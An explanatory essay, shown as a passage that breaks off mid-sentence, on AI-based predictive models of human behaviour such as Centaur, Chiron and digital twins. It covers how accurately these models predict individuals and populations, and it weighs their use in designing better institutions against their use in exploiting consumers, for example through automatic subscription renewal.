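# Predictive models of human behaviour: better institutions or more effective exploitation

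## What behavioural models are and why they can serve opposite ends

A behavioural model predicts what a person or group will do, given a description of them and their situation. For most of the twentieth century such models were small sets of equations. In the 2020s researchers began to train large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, on records of what people had said and chosen. An employer or a government can use a behavioural model to write rules that suit the people who live under them. A seller or a political campaign can use one, quite possibly the same one, to exploit the mistakes those people predictably make.

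Defaults are a good example. People tend to stay with whatever option applies if they do nothing, and pension plans can put that habit to work. In April 1998 a large US company in health care and insurance began to enrol new employees automatically in its 401(k) plan, a retirement account that American workers pay into out of their wages. Earlier hires had to sign up. The new ones could opt out, or change their contribution, whenever they liked. Madrian and Shea (2000), in *The Power of Suggestion*, compared the two cohorts at the same length of service: 86% of the new hires were in the plan, against 37% of the earlier ones. (The long-run effect on savings is weaker than such figures suggest, as Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, found, partly because people change jobs and withdraw the money.)

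Subscriptions that renew automatically rely on the same habit. Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025), in *Selling Subscriptions*, used records from a US payment card network to study what happens when a customer's card expires or goes missing. The customer usually has to provide new billing details, and so has to decide again whether to keep paying. Cancellations jumped in that month at all ten services in the data, which suggests that many customers had been paying for something they no longer wanted. Taking the initial pool of subscribers as given, the authors estimate that this inertia roughly doubles sellers' revenue on average.

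One version of their estimate comes from a simple behavioural model. A subscriber cancels once the service is worth less to them than its price, but in an ordinary month they consider whether to cancel only with probability λ. The average λ across the ten services is 0.18, so someone who has stopped wanting a service takes between five and six months, on average, to reconsider it. Such an estimate is as useful to a pension trustee, who learns that members will stay on the default contribution and that it should therefore be a good one, as to a seller, who learns that a free trial should roll over into a paid contract.

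Good intentions do not guarantee a good default. At the company Madrian and Shea studied, three-quarters of the new participants stayed at its default contribution rate of 3%, and some of them would probably have chosen a higher rate if they had enrolled on their own.

### Predicting a person and predicting a population

The simplest behavioural models have one parameter. Chiron, near the other end of the range, is a language model that Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, trained on questionnaires, essays, online posts and the published results of social science experiments. Their training and test data contain 288,307 person records and about 1.4 million decisions. They use Chiron for two kinds of prediction that are easy to confuse.

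Individual prediction means predicting what one particular person will do. Researchers give a model a record of that person, such as survey answers about family and work, and a question whose answer they have held back, such as how justifiable it is to cheat on taxes. The prediction is correct if it matches the answer the person gave.

Population prediction means predicting the average or the spread of responses in a group. Here the input is the text of an experiment, such as a workplace negotiation with one of two framings. The researchers draw many answers from the model and compare their average and spread with those of the human participants.

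A model can predict individuals badly and groups well. Suppose 70% of a group will accept an offer, and nothing in the data distinguishes them from those who will refuse. The best guess for each member is that they will accept, which is wrong 30% of the time, but a forecast of 70% acceptance for the group is exactly right. Chiron's results show a roughly similar pattern. Its mean accuracy on individuals across 29 behavioural domains was 0.50, against 0.39 to 0.42 for leading general-purpose models, while in simulated experiments it predicted the direction of the effect correctly 90.5% of the time. The two scores are not directly comparable, but they are a reason not to assume that a model that predicts groups well also understands individuals.

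Setting a tax mostly requires population prediction, while tailoring a price or an appeal to each target requires individual prediction. But exploitation does not always require individual prediction. A company that sells by automatic renewal can profit without knowing which customers will forget to cancel, as long as enough of them do.

### Predicting an outcome and predicting an effect

People who ask for a prediction often want to know how much something they do would change the outcome. This change is called a treatment effect, and a model can predict outcomes well but estimate treatment effects poorly, or the reverse.

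*Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) tests ways for a college to choose which students to remind to renew their financial aid when it can't remind them all. It uses data from the City University of New York, which sent text and email reminders to a random selection of its students in 2017 and 2018. In the first year, the reminders raised the share of students who filed on time from 37% to 43%. Students in the middle of the range of predicted likelihood to file responded best, while targeting those predicted to be least likely to file did very poorly. The paper's preferred rule, applied to half the students, captured about 75% of the gain from reminding everyone.

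In symbols, let Y(1) be whether a student files if reminded, Y(0) whether the same student files if not, and X what the college knows about the student beforehand. The quantity the college needs is

$$\tau(x) = E[\,Y(1) - Y(0) \mid X = x\,],$$

the average difference the reminder makes among students with characteristics x. Nobody ever observes both Y(1) and Y(0) for one student, which is why records of past behaviour seldom suffice and why a randomised trial does: it supplies similar students on both sides of the comparison. The result in the middle of the range also has a simple arithmetic behind it. If a reminder multiplies everybody's odds of filing by the same factor, a push that takes one student from a 50% chance to 56% takes another from 5% to only about 6%.

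Sellers can make the same mistake. In *Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia*, Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain (2026) randomised trial offers among 1.4 million readers who had reached a European newspaper's paywall. Some offers renewed automatically into a paid subscription and others lapsed unless the reader renewed. Among readers who took the trial, conversion to at least a month of paid subscription was 1,200% higher under automatic renewal. Among everyone who received an offer, however, automatic renewal cut initial take-up by 35% and the total number of subscribers by 23% over 20 months. Most readers prone to inertia knew this about themselves and did not sign up. A model that predicts who will forget to cancel is therefore not enough to show how automatic renewal affects the business. The doubling of revenue that Einav and colleagues estimate takes sign-ups as given, so it leaves out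 this reaction.

### Mechanisms and the rational participant

A mechanism is a set of rules that turns people's choices into outcomes. An auction turns bids into a sale and a price, and a voting system turns ballots into a winner. Larger institutions, such as a tax system or a labour market, contain many mechanisms. Mechanism design is the branch of economics concerned with finding rules that achieve a chosen goal. *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, an experiment in having software devise economic rules, describes the task as controlling "the flow of wealth, information or power" among people who have their own incentives.

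A mechanism's rules determine the outcome of each combination of choices, but not what people want or how they choose. The designer has to make assumptions about both, so every mechanism relies on a behavioural model, even if nobody has written it down.

Designers traditionally assumed that participants were rational and self-interested, and the second-price auction shows how much they can achieve with that assumption. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) begins with two buyers who each submit one sealed bid. If the winner pays their own bid, both have reason to bid less than the item is worth to them. If the price is fixed in advance and the highest bid only decides who gets the item, both have reason to exaggerate. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. A buyer who values the item at 100 gains nothing by bidding 80,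 since they could lose an item they would gladly have bought at 90. Bidding 120 doesn't help either, since the only extra auctions it wins are those at a price above 100. Each buyer therefore does best by bidding what the item is worth to them, whatever the rival does, and the item goes to whoever values it most.

The proof assumes bidders who can follow this reasoning, or who behave as if they could. The US National Academies' *Behavioral Economics* (2023), a review of the field for policymakers, sets out the usual assumptions: people know their own objectives, always act to maximise them, perceive the world accurately and keep the same preferences over time. Most economists regard these assumptions as approximate, but close enough to reality to support predictions about taxes and subsidies. Assuming rationality also lets a designer prove something about a rule without observing any participants,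 which is useful because preferences are private and people may have reason to misstate them. Machine learning did not immediately end the reliance on such assumptions. *HCMD-zero* (2022), a paper on learning mechanisms from data, notes that most methods still made strong assumptions, either about participants, such as their rationality, or about the available knowledge and data. Its own method imitates recorded human play and assumes nothing about the players' goals.

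Behavioural economics grew out of evidence that the approximation fails in regular ways. The National Academies trace it to two lines of work, the first of them psychological. Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that people settle for a good enough option instead of searching for the best one. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky documented the mental shortcuts people use to judge probability, and proposed in 1979 that people weigh outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. The economist Richard Thaler drew attention to present bias, the extra weight people give to the near term. The second line came from economists who tested game theory in the laboratory and repeatedly found that players were more generous and more trusting than the theory predicted.

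In later field studies, grocery shoppers bought less when the price label showed the sales tax, although the total at the till was unchanged. When a health insurer introduced a high deductible for most care but exempted preventive care, employees cut back on preventive care as well. They had noticed the change in incentives but missed the exemption.

These departures are useful to a modeller because they follow a pattern. If people erred at random, nobody could design around a particular mistake or profit from it. Some departures, such as caring about fairness, are preferences rather than mistakes, and behavioural models cover these too. But errors of attention tend to fall on the people who can least afford the loss. One company accidentally offered health plans that were plainly worse than others on its list. The employees who stuck with them lost hundreds of dollars and were likely to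 be low-paid.

### Exploitation, manipulation and dual use

Exploitation means using a predictable weakness in someone's choices for one's own gain in a way that leaves that person worse off. Automatic renewal of a newspaper subscription exploits a subscriber who has forgotten about it, but is a small convenience for one who reads the paper every morning. Automatic enrolment relies on the same inertia, but it is not exploitation when the employee ends up better off.

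Manipulation is influence that bypasses or subverts a person's judgement, though philosophers dispute the exact definition. It doesn't depend on who gains, so a doctor may manipulate a patient for the patient's own good. A seller may exploit a customer without influencing them at all, simply by continuing to charge their card.

A technology is dual-use if it can bring large social benefits and also serve harmful ends. For behavioural models the reason is visible in the mathematics. Write p(a | x, s) for the predicted probability that person x does a in situation s. Whoever uses the model chooses the situation that maximises the expected value of some objective V:

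$$\max_{s} \sum_{a} p(a \mid x, s)\, V(a).$$

A benevolent designer sets the objective, V, to the person's welfare, while an exploiter sets it to their own revenue. Both use the same predictive model, p, which is the expensive part to build.

*OdysSim* (2026) introduces a model for simulating human behaviour and describes such models as dual-use, because the fidelity that makes them good for research could also make automated conversation feel more human than users expect. Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026) give starker examples in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*. A simulation of the crowd at a large event can improve the evacuation plan or show an attacker where to do the most harm. A simulation of how immigrants respond to policy can help a government design services for them or find the harshest workable deportation strategy. They attribute the difference between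 helpful and harmful uses to the balance of power between the institution that runs the simulation and the people it simulates.

### The optimistic claim and the worry

The optimistic claim is that rules fitted to real people work better than rules fitted to ideal ones. Tacchetti and colleagues say more cautiously that designing successful mechanisms may require a model of how people actually behave, since human decisions are noisy, idiosyncratic and limited by how far ahead people think. A stronger argument is that every rule already assumes something about the people under it, so a designer who declines to model them is relying on a worse model. Those harmed are often the people the rule was supposed to help, like the roughly one in four eligible Americans who, by the National Academies' account, never claim a tax credit meant for low earners. Refusing to build good models would also do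 little to stop exploiters, who were using automatic renewal long before language models existed.

The opposing worry is that knowledge of human weaknesses is most valuable to those who profit from them. *Cognitive Digital Twins* (Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias et al., 2026) describes a hypothetical clinic that keeps a simulated copy of a patient, Diego, and tests messages on it before sending them to him, for example to see whether a blunt message about avoidance would motivate him or deepen his shame. A prediction that helps a therapist avoid shaming Diego could equally help a platform choose the message that exploits him best, and a third party could build such a copy from data already in circulation without his knowledge. On this view, the more accurate a model of someone's vulnerabilities is, the more dangerous it is in the wrong hands. Another argument is that exploiters have more use for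 predictions, because they can't ask Diego what he wants as someone helping him could, and that they have a revenue stream to pay for them.

Behavioural models could plausibly improve institutions and also make exploitation more effective, and general argument will not settle which effect matters more. Much depends on how accurately the models predict the behaviour of individuals as well as groups, and how people would respond to an action as well as what they would do without it. A model that predicts groups well but individuals badly would help people who write rules more than people who tailor appeals to individuals.

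Accuracy may also add less to each use than it seems to. When Miller and colleagues simulated a newspaper that picked the best contract for each reader, a reader's predicted naivety about their own inertia was only a weak guide to who should get automatic renewal. They conclude that targeting contracts by naivety had limited value at this newspaper, where they estimate that 83% to 92% of the readers prone to inertia were aware of it.

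Who holds the models also matters, because the same level of accuracy would have very different consequences if only public agencies had them than if only advertisers did. Ye and colleagues have posted Chiron's code, model and data online.

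## How the models are built and how well they predict

Most recent behavioural models start from a large language model, a network trained to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. People often write about what they do and why, so the network already contains a lot of information about behaviour. Researchers then train it further on recorded choices, give it one person's history, or ask it to predict the result of an experiment.

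### Three ways to build one

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on specialised data. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, used it to build Centaur. They gathered trial-by-trial records from 160 psychology experiments, in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices. Some of these were memory tests. In others, people chose again and again between slot machines whose payouts they had to discover. The team rewrote each session as plain text, with the instructions, the events and the participant's responses in order, and named the collection Psych-101. They then passed it once through Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, and adjusted the model to raise the probability of the responses people had actually given. For a session with T responses, training minimises

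$$-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(a_t \mid x_t,\ a_1,\dots,a_{t-1}),$$

where a_t is the participant's response number t and x_t is the rest of the text up to that point. Only responses count towards the sum, so the training concentrates on what people do and ignores how experimenters phrase things. The original network stayed fixed. The team trained a small set of extra parameters, equal to 0.15% of the network's own, which took about five days on one processor.

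A digital twin, a simulated copy of a particular person, needs no training of this kind. The researcher pastes the person's record into the model's input, adds a new question and instructs the model to answer as that person would. Twins differ mainly in what that record contains. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Science Advances*) used each person's answers to more than 500 survey and test questions, which had taken nearly two and a half hours on average to complete. For *LLM Agents Grounded in Self-Reports Enable General-Purpose Simulation of Individuals* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an automated interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, on subjects from their childhood to their views on society. The whole transcript served as that person's record.

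Forecasting an experiment requires no data about real individuals. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues gave GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, the materials for each condition of an experiment and prompted it to simulate the responses of a representative sample of Americans. They then compared the results across conditions. If the simulated people who read one message rate a policy 4.6 out of 7 on average, and those who read another rate it 4.2, the predicted treatment effect is 0.4 points.

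### Noise ceilings and baselines

People often answer the same question differently on different days. When Park and colleagues had participants repeat their surveys after two weeks, they gave the same answers on the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, only 79.53% of the time. It seems unfair to expect a model to match people's answers more often than they match their own, so researchers often divide a model's accuracy by this consistency rate, called the noise ceiling. The agents that Park and colleagues built from interviews matched 65.67% of the answers, which the study reports as an accuracy of 83% (65.67 / 79.53 ≈ 0.83).

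The word "ceiling" is slightly misleading, because a model can score above 100% on the normalised scale. If someone says yes to a question with a probability of 80% each time, independently of their earlier answers, two of their answers agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68), but a model that always predicts yes is right 80% of the time. A score of 83% therefore does not mean that a model has captured 83% of what there is to know about a person.

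It is also hard to interpret without a baseline, the score of a much simpler method. The survey questions had 3.31 possible answers on average, so random guessing would be right about 30% of the time, which is 38% of the ceiling. Agents that received only a participant's age, gender, race and political ideology reached 74% of the ceiling. The two-hour interview added nine points, which is about seven percentage points in raw accuracy, or ten more correct answers in 150.

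Peng and colleagues use a different measure, which needs even more care to interpret. They define accuracy as one minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, as a fraction of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin scores 0.833. Random answers scored 0.629 in their data. If people's answers were spread evenly across the scale, always choosing the midpoint would score 0.75.

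For this reason they also report a correlation across people, which measures whether the twins of people who gave high answers also gave high answers. Always choosing the midpoint gets no credit on this measure. But a correlation ignores errors of level, so it is still perfect if every twin answers exactly one point too high. A high correlation is enough for sorting people, but predicting what a particular person will say also requires accuracy.

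### Centaur and its critics

Binz and colleagues held back 10% of the participants in each experiment and tested how well Centaur predicted their choices. Centaur's average error, measured by the formula that training minimises, was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama without the fine-tuning and 0.56 for a set of specialised cognitive science models (lower is better). In terms of probability, Centaur gave about 64% to the choice a person actually made (as a geometric mean), against 56% for Llama and 57% for the specialised models. It did better than the specialised models in all but one experiment.

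The team also changed the tasks. Psych-101 contains a game about spaceships looking for treasure on other planets, and Centaur predicted choices well in a version of the same game about magic carpets. It also did well on a game with three slot machines, although the training data included games with two machines and with more than three, but none with three. The team had deliberately left logical reasoning out of the training data, but fine-tuning still reduced the error on it from 1.92 to 1.65.

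In all these tests, the model receives the participant's real earlier choices before it predicts the next one. Running Centaur on its own earlier choices is harder, since mistakes can build up. When it did this in one slot machine game, it earned about as much as people did (an average of 54.12 points, against 52.78) and explored unfamiliar machines in a similar way.

The paper describes Centaur as able to predict and simulate behaviour in any experiment that can be put into words. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) notes that this claim soon drew pointed methodological critiques and a debate about what exactly the model predicts. Jeffrey Bowers and other psychologists gave Centaur a digit-span test. People can usually repeat about seven digits, but Centaur repeated more than 200. Wei Liu and Nai Ding altered the task instructions, in one version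 replacing them with an order always to press a particular key. A model that interpreted the order correctly should have predicted that key every time. Centaur instead kept predicting the choices people had made under the original instructions, less accurately than before but on some tasks still better than the specialised models.

A superhuman memory hardly matters for predicting which slot machine someone will choose, but it matters a great deal for simulating a customer who forgets to cancel a subscription. The altered instructions are a more serious problem for designing rules, because a designer changes the instructions and wants to know how people will react. If Centaur's accuracy comes partly from patterns in the sequence of choices, such as a habit of repeating the last one, it could predict well under the old rules and badly under new ones. The magic carpet and third slot machine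 tasks are evidence against the strongest version of this criticism, but both closely resembled tasks in the training data.

Centaur also has little information about who the participants are. Binz and colleagues acknowledge that Psych-101 neglects individual differences such as age, personality and economic circumstances, and say they would like to add them. When Peng and colleagues used Centaur to build digital twins, it performed worse than GPT-4.1, a general-purpose model. They suggest this may be partly because Centaur is built on an older Llama model, or because of how they formatted the questions.

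### Chiron's three training goals

Other groups have fine-tuned models on broader data. Be.FM, for example, combines experiments, surveys and the research literature. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments, and in studies the model had never seen, its predictions matched the distribution of human answers 36% better. Chiron, which Ye and colleagues released in November 2026, is the most ambitious of these models. It starts from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a Chinese model, and its training minimises a weighted sum of three errors:

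$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + 8\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{meas}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{pop}}.$$

The prediction error, L_pred, is the model's error on answers withheld from individual people's records.

L_meas is about psychological measurement. The researchers read scores for 109 traits, such as extraversion and anxiety, from the network's internal state at the end of the record, before any question appears. They compare these with scores from questionnaires or with other reference scores, many of them from synthetic stories and answers. They expect an internal summary containing stable traits to help the model predict unfamiliar choices. On people's own writing, the trait scores correlated with self-reports at 0.390, against 0.320 to 0.353 for the general-purpose models.

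L_pop concerns groups. Ye and colleagues wanted each participant's answers, but published experiments usually report only averages, standard deviations and effect sizes. They therefore constructed synthetic respondents for 63 experiments. They started with answers that several language models had given to the same questions and reweighted them to approach the published figures. Language models seldom give extreme answers, so reweighting alone could not always reproduce the human spread. The researchers then edited as few answers as they could until the group matched the published figures, and adjusted pairs of conditions together so that the treatment effects matched as well. They trained Chiron on the resulting 23,191 synthetic respondents.

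This procedure can teach a model how widely people's answers vary and how far a treatment moves the average, but not much about which answers the same person tends to give together, because that part of the data still comes from language models. The procedure also carries over any errors in the published literature, which consists mostly of statistically significant findings.

### How much of Chiron's lead is about the person

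Chiron was 50.4% accurate on individuals, almost nine percentage points ahead of the best of three general-purpose models (GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash), which ran with reasoning switched off. But in 25 of the 29 domains, Chiron had trained on other people's answers to the same kinds of questions, and there it led the best general-purpose model by almost ten points. In the four domains left out of its prediction training, it led by about two points, 39.1% to 37.0%.

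Much of the advantage therefore probably comes from learning how people in general answer particular questionnaires, which is useful but is not knowledge of the individual. A simple check would be to always choose the most common answer to each question and see how much of the 50.4% that leaves unexplained, but the results tables contain no such baseline. Chiron achieved one of its best scores, 89%, on questions that a language model had written from people's blog posts, where training may also have taught it the habits of the model that wrote the questions.

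In the simulations of experiments, the largest gap is in effect sizes. Chiron's average error was 0.224, against 1.254 to 3.895 for the three general models. These figures are in units of Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups:

$$d = \frac{\bar{y}_1 - \bar{y}_0}{s}.$$

An error of 3.895 is far larger than most effects in psychology, which are well below 1. It arises because the simulated participants are too alike. If a treatment raises the average answer by half a point on a seven-point scale, and the standard deviation among people is 1.25, the effect size d is 0.4. If simulated participants show the same half-point rise but their standard deviation is only 0.1, d is 5. The general models' errors may therefore overstate how wrong they were about the treatment's effect on the average answer. The Qwen model had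 a much lower error, 0.798, even without the new training. Ye and colleagues attribute the general models' larger errors to the later stages of training that make chatbots helpful and agreeable, because these push answers towards the typical.

On other measures the gap is narrower. Chiron predicted the direction of the effect correctly in 38 of 42 comparisons, and the general models in 33 to 35. In predicting whether a result would be statistically significant, Chiron correctly identified 14 effects that were absent in people, compared with 2 to 5 for the other models, but it also missed more of the real effects. In total, the published scores work out to 34 correct predictions out of 53 for Chiron and 32 to 36 for the others. All these results come from 15 experiments, and the effect sizes from only eight of them.

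### Digital twins and interviews

The most thorough test of digital twins is the one by Peng and colleagues. In 2025 they invited people who had already answered the 500 questions to take part in 19 new studies, on subjects from political donations to luxury goods, and put the same questions to their twins. The researchers registered 164 outcomes in advance, and 1,784 people took part. An earlier test of these twins had reported an accuracy of 88% relative to people's own consistency, but had not compared them with anything simpler. The new study did:

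| What the model received about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| The full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Predictions from the full record were not significantly more accurate than predictions from the 14 demographic facts. The gain in correlation was real but modest, so the personal history helps to rank people but hardly helps to predict what any of them will say. Newer or different models gave similar results, and the best version reached a correlation of 0.232.

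Peng and colleagues describe five distortions. One is that the twins vary too little. Their answers were less spread out than people's in 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were closer to those of a model with no personal information than to those of the people they were supposed to copy. The twins were also stereotyped, since their answers most resembled those of twins built from demographics alone. They were also more accurate for people with more education and income, and for those with moderate political views and moderate religious attendance.

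The twins' answers also had a political slant. Compared with their human counterparts' answers, they showed more trust in other people, more support for regulating fees and surcharges, and less concern about hiring algorithms and targeted advertising. A government or advertiser that relied only on the twins might underestimate how much people mind targeted advertising.

The last distortion, which the authors call hyper-rationality, matters most for anyone interested in people's mistakes. Twins tended to give the right answer to factual questions that people got wrong. They did not show the attraction effect, in which an inferior option makes a similar but better one more popular, or the compromise effect, in which people drift towards the middle option. Twins strongly favoured the default in a classic experiment on defaults, but showed no default effect in a new one. The authors think the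 models had probably absorbed the published result. A twin that reproduces the bias only in the textbook example would be a poor guide for both a pension trustee and a seller of subscriptions.

Park and colleagues are much more optimistic, but the two studies contradict each other less than they seem to. Park and colleagues' demographic baseline was easier to beat because it used only four facts about each person, while Peng and colleagues' used fourteen, including income, religion and party. Park and colleagues also tested their agents on questions closer to the material the agents were built from. Interviews about someone's life and opinions overlap heavily with a survey of social attitudes, and the agents built from surveys received the person's other answers to the same survey. The new studies by Peng and colleagues, by contrast, asked about hiring algorithms and luxury brands.

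Peng and colleagues objected, among other things, that the record and the test overlapped in the first version of the interview study, which reported 85%. In the revised version, Park and colleagues removed 27 survey questions that duplicated interview questions, and the figure is 83%. Agents with both interviews and surveys reached 86%.

The correlations also measure different things. Park and colleagues compute them across questions for each person, while Peng and colleagues compute them across people for each question. If nearly everybody agrees strongly with one statement and disagrees with another, a model that has learned this will get a high correlation for every person, even if it can't tell any two people apart. A seller who wants to know which customers will pay more needs the correlation across people.

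The interviews seem to contain information that surveys miss. In five economic games with real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger, the normalised correlation was 0.66 for agents built from interviews and 0.38 for those built from surveys, although their average errors did not differ significantly. Even when the researchers randomly removed 80% of each interview transcript, accuracy on the survey fell only from 83% to 79%.

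### Forecasting experiments

In 2026, *Nature* published a study by Hewitt and colleagues that tested how well GPT-4 predicts the results of survey experiments. Experiments on real people take a lot of time and money, as the economist Steve Bickley pointed out when the study appeared. The earlier working paper reported a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual treatment effects, across 476 effects from 70 experiments. In the *Nature* version, which covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants, GPT-4 did about as well as the pooled forecasts of human judges. The correlation stayed high for studies that were not public before GPT-4's training data ended, so the model was not just repeating results it had seen.

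In *Can large language models help predict results*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) found a similar result when they compared forecasts for a single large experiment on emotions, gender and social perception. The correlation between forecasts and measured effects was 0.89 for GPT-4, 0.87 for a group of 119 experts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5, GPT-4's predecessor.

These correlations measure whether a model puts effects in the right order, so a model that doubled every effect would still score perfectly. GPT-4 systematically overestimated effects, which need not matter to a researcher choosing which of ten messages to test but would matter to a finance ministry deciding whether a reminder letter is worth the postage. The *Nature* version also reports lower correlations for megastudies, which are very large experiments that test many interventions against each other, though pooled expert forecasts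 did no better there. Ministries and marketing departments face roughly the same task when they choose between several plausible interventions.

Predictions of experiments outside surveys are harder to judge from the published scores. *The AI interviewer*, a paper on automated interviewing, cites an accuracy of about 78% for language-model predictions of 276 field experiments in economics. *Simulating Public Opinion*, which compares language models with older statistical methods, reports that the predictions were less accurate for studies on gender and in non-Western settings. A model that is wrong mainly about women or poorer countries could score well on average and still lead to bad policy.

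*The AI interviewer* also cites a study that used GPT-4 to replicate 154 psychology experiments. The replications reproduced 76% of main effects, which are average differences between conditions, but only 47% of interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another. For instance, a warning might persuade cautious people but put off confident ones, and a forecast of the average effect would miss this. Tailoring an intervention to the person, whether to help or to exploit them, depends on such interactions.

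Some researchers now prefer to combine simulated and human answers. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* describes simulated respondents as an unreliable replacement for people, and mainly studies ways to use model predictions alongside human data. Combining the two is attractive because real answers can reveal a model's errors before anyone acts on them.

### What limits prediction

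Some of the error in these results will disappear with better models, and some will not. Write Y for what a person does and X for everything the model receives about that person and the situation. Then

$$Y = m(X) + \varepsilon,$$

where m(X) is the average behaviour of everyone with the same X, and ε is the individual's departure from it. The best possible model learns m exactly. It still can't predict ε, however large the model is, because nothing in X contains any information about it.

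The Fragile Families Challenge gave an early idea of how much predictive models can leave unexplained. The organisers gave 160 teams data on more than 4,000 American families, with almost 13,000 variables covering a child's life from birth to age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age fifteen, including school grades and whether the family had been evicted. In the results, published in 2020, the best entries explained about 20% of the variation in grades and in material hardship, and about 5% in the other four outcomes. They did only slightly better than a regression with four variables.

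Peng and colleagues ran a similar check on their twins. For each outcome, they trained a conventional machine-learning model on the full personal records and other participants' real answers to the same question. Even when trained on 650 of these answers, the model's predictions had a correlation below 0.29 with the remaining participants' answers, which corresponds to less than 9% of the variation. A twin, which is given no answers to the question, did as well as the conventional model trained on about 180. The language model therefore makes decent use of the record, and its predictions are limited mainly by how much information the record contains.

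Other records, such as purchase histories, may contain more information about a person than five hundred survey answers. A company that has watched a customer for ten years may predict next month's order very well, though neither the twin studies nor Chiron tests this. They do suggest that the company would have more trouble predicting how the same customer will react to something new.

Averages are easier. Suppose a model's error about person i is b + u_i, where b is an error it makes about everyone and the u_i are independent errors that average to zero. The error in its prediction for a group of n people is then

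$$b + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i,$$

and the second term shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n. In a group of 10,000 it is a hundredth of its size for one person. The shared error b does not shrink at all. The twins' average answers were off by 0.352 standard deviations, about the error one would expect from a survey of ten people, which is poor for something meant to replace a survey of thousands.

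A treatment effect, however, is the difference between two averages. If the model overstates people's trust or their liking for technology by the same amount in both conditions, the bias b cancels. This probably explains why language models can correctly predict which message will change people's opinions more, even when their estimates of those opinions are clearly wrong. The bias doesn't cancel if the treatment changes it, as it would in an experiment about trust.

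Models now clearly predict populations better than individuals, at least for the direction and ranking of average effects in experiments where people read text and answer questions. The evidence is weaker for the size of effects and for rules unlike any in the training data. Predictions about individuals in unfamiliar situations are much weaker. If predictions and answers follow a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.2 between them means that about 56% of the people a model places in the upper half of a group belong there, compared with 50% by chance. That is nearly useless for a decision about one patient or job applicant, but a company with ten million customers might still make money from it.

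## Designing rules by testing them on simulated people

Someone who writes a rule mostly needs to know how a group will respond, which is what behavioural models predict best. But the rule is usually new, and the model's training data come from people who lived under other rules. Around 2020, a few research teams at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind and the software company Salesforce began designing economic rules by testing them on simulated people.

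### The design loop

In the DeepMind version, researchers pay people to play an economic game under a variety of rules and record every choice. They train a neural network to imitate the players. Then they let a second network propose a rule, run it on the imitated players, and adjust it in whatever direction raises its score. They test the winning rule on new people, whose choices join the training data for the next round. In symbols, the designer looks for

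$$p^{*}=\arg\max_{p}\ \mathbb{E}_{a\sim q(\cdot\mid p)}\big[W(a)\big],$$

where p is now the rule, q is the behavioural model, a is everything the simulated players do under that rule, and W is the objective, which could as easily be a seller's revenue as the players' welfare.

The search uses simulated players because it requires more games than anyone could pay people to play. For Democratic AI, the best-known use of the loop, the team adjusted the rule 10,000 times and simulated 1,024 games for each adjustment, or about ten million games in total.

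The test on new people matters because picking the rule with the best predicted results favours rules that the model overrates. Suppose a hundred rules are equally good, and the model's estimate of each is off by an independent, normally distributed error. The rule that looks best will then look better than it is by about 2.5 standard deviations of that error. A model that is accurate on average can therefore still lead its user to choose a bad rule.

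### An investment game and its rules

In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) applied the loop to the old political question of how people should divide wealth they produce together. Four strangers play online for ten rounds. One of them, the head player, receives 10 coins each round. The other three, the tail players, all receive the same amount as one another, either 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 coins each, and this amount stays the same in every round. Everyone decides privately how much to put into a common fund and keeps the rest. The fund grows by 60%, and a rule divides it among the players.

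The team began with three rules from political philosophy. Here c_i is player i's contribution, C is the total contribution, ρ_i is the fraction of their coins that player i contributes, and P is the sum of these fractions. The last two columns of the table show the payouts when the head player contributes 5 of 10 coins and each tail player contributes both of their 2 coins.

| Rule | Payout to player i | Head player | Each tail player |
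|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 1.6 × C / 4 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian | 1.6 × c_i | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 1.6 × C × ρ_i / P | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Under the strict egalitarian rule, a player who contributes a coin gets only 0.4 of a coin back, so players do better by letting others contribute, and contributions fell from round to round. The libertarian rule returns 1.6 coins for each coin contributed. Head players learned to contribute more under it, but it also lets them pull further ahead of the others.

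The liberal egalitarian rule rewards people for what they give relative to what they have, so it can leave the head player with less than the 10 coins they could have kept. If everyone contributes everything, each player receives 4 + 1.2e coins, where e is a tail player's endowment. This is 6.4 coins when e is 2 and 8.8 when e is 4. Head players' contributions stayed flat in these games, while tail players quickly learned to contribute.

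To find a better rule, the team trained small networks on about 4,800 earlier games to predict each player's next contribution. They modelled votes separately. Pilot games had shown that people's votes depended mostly on how much a rule paid them relative to their endowment, so a simulated player votes for rule A over rule B with probability

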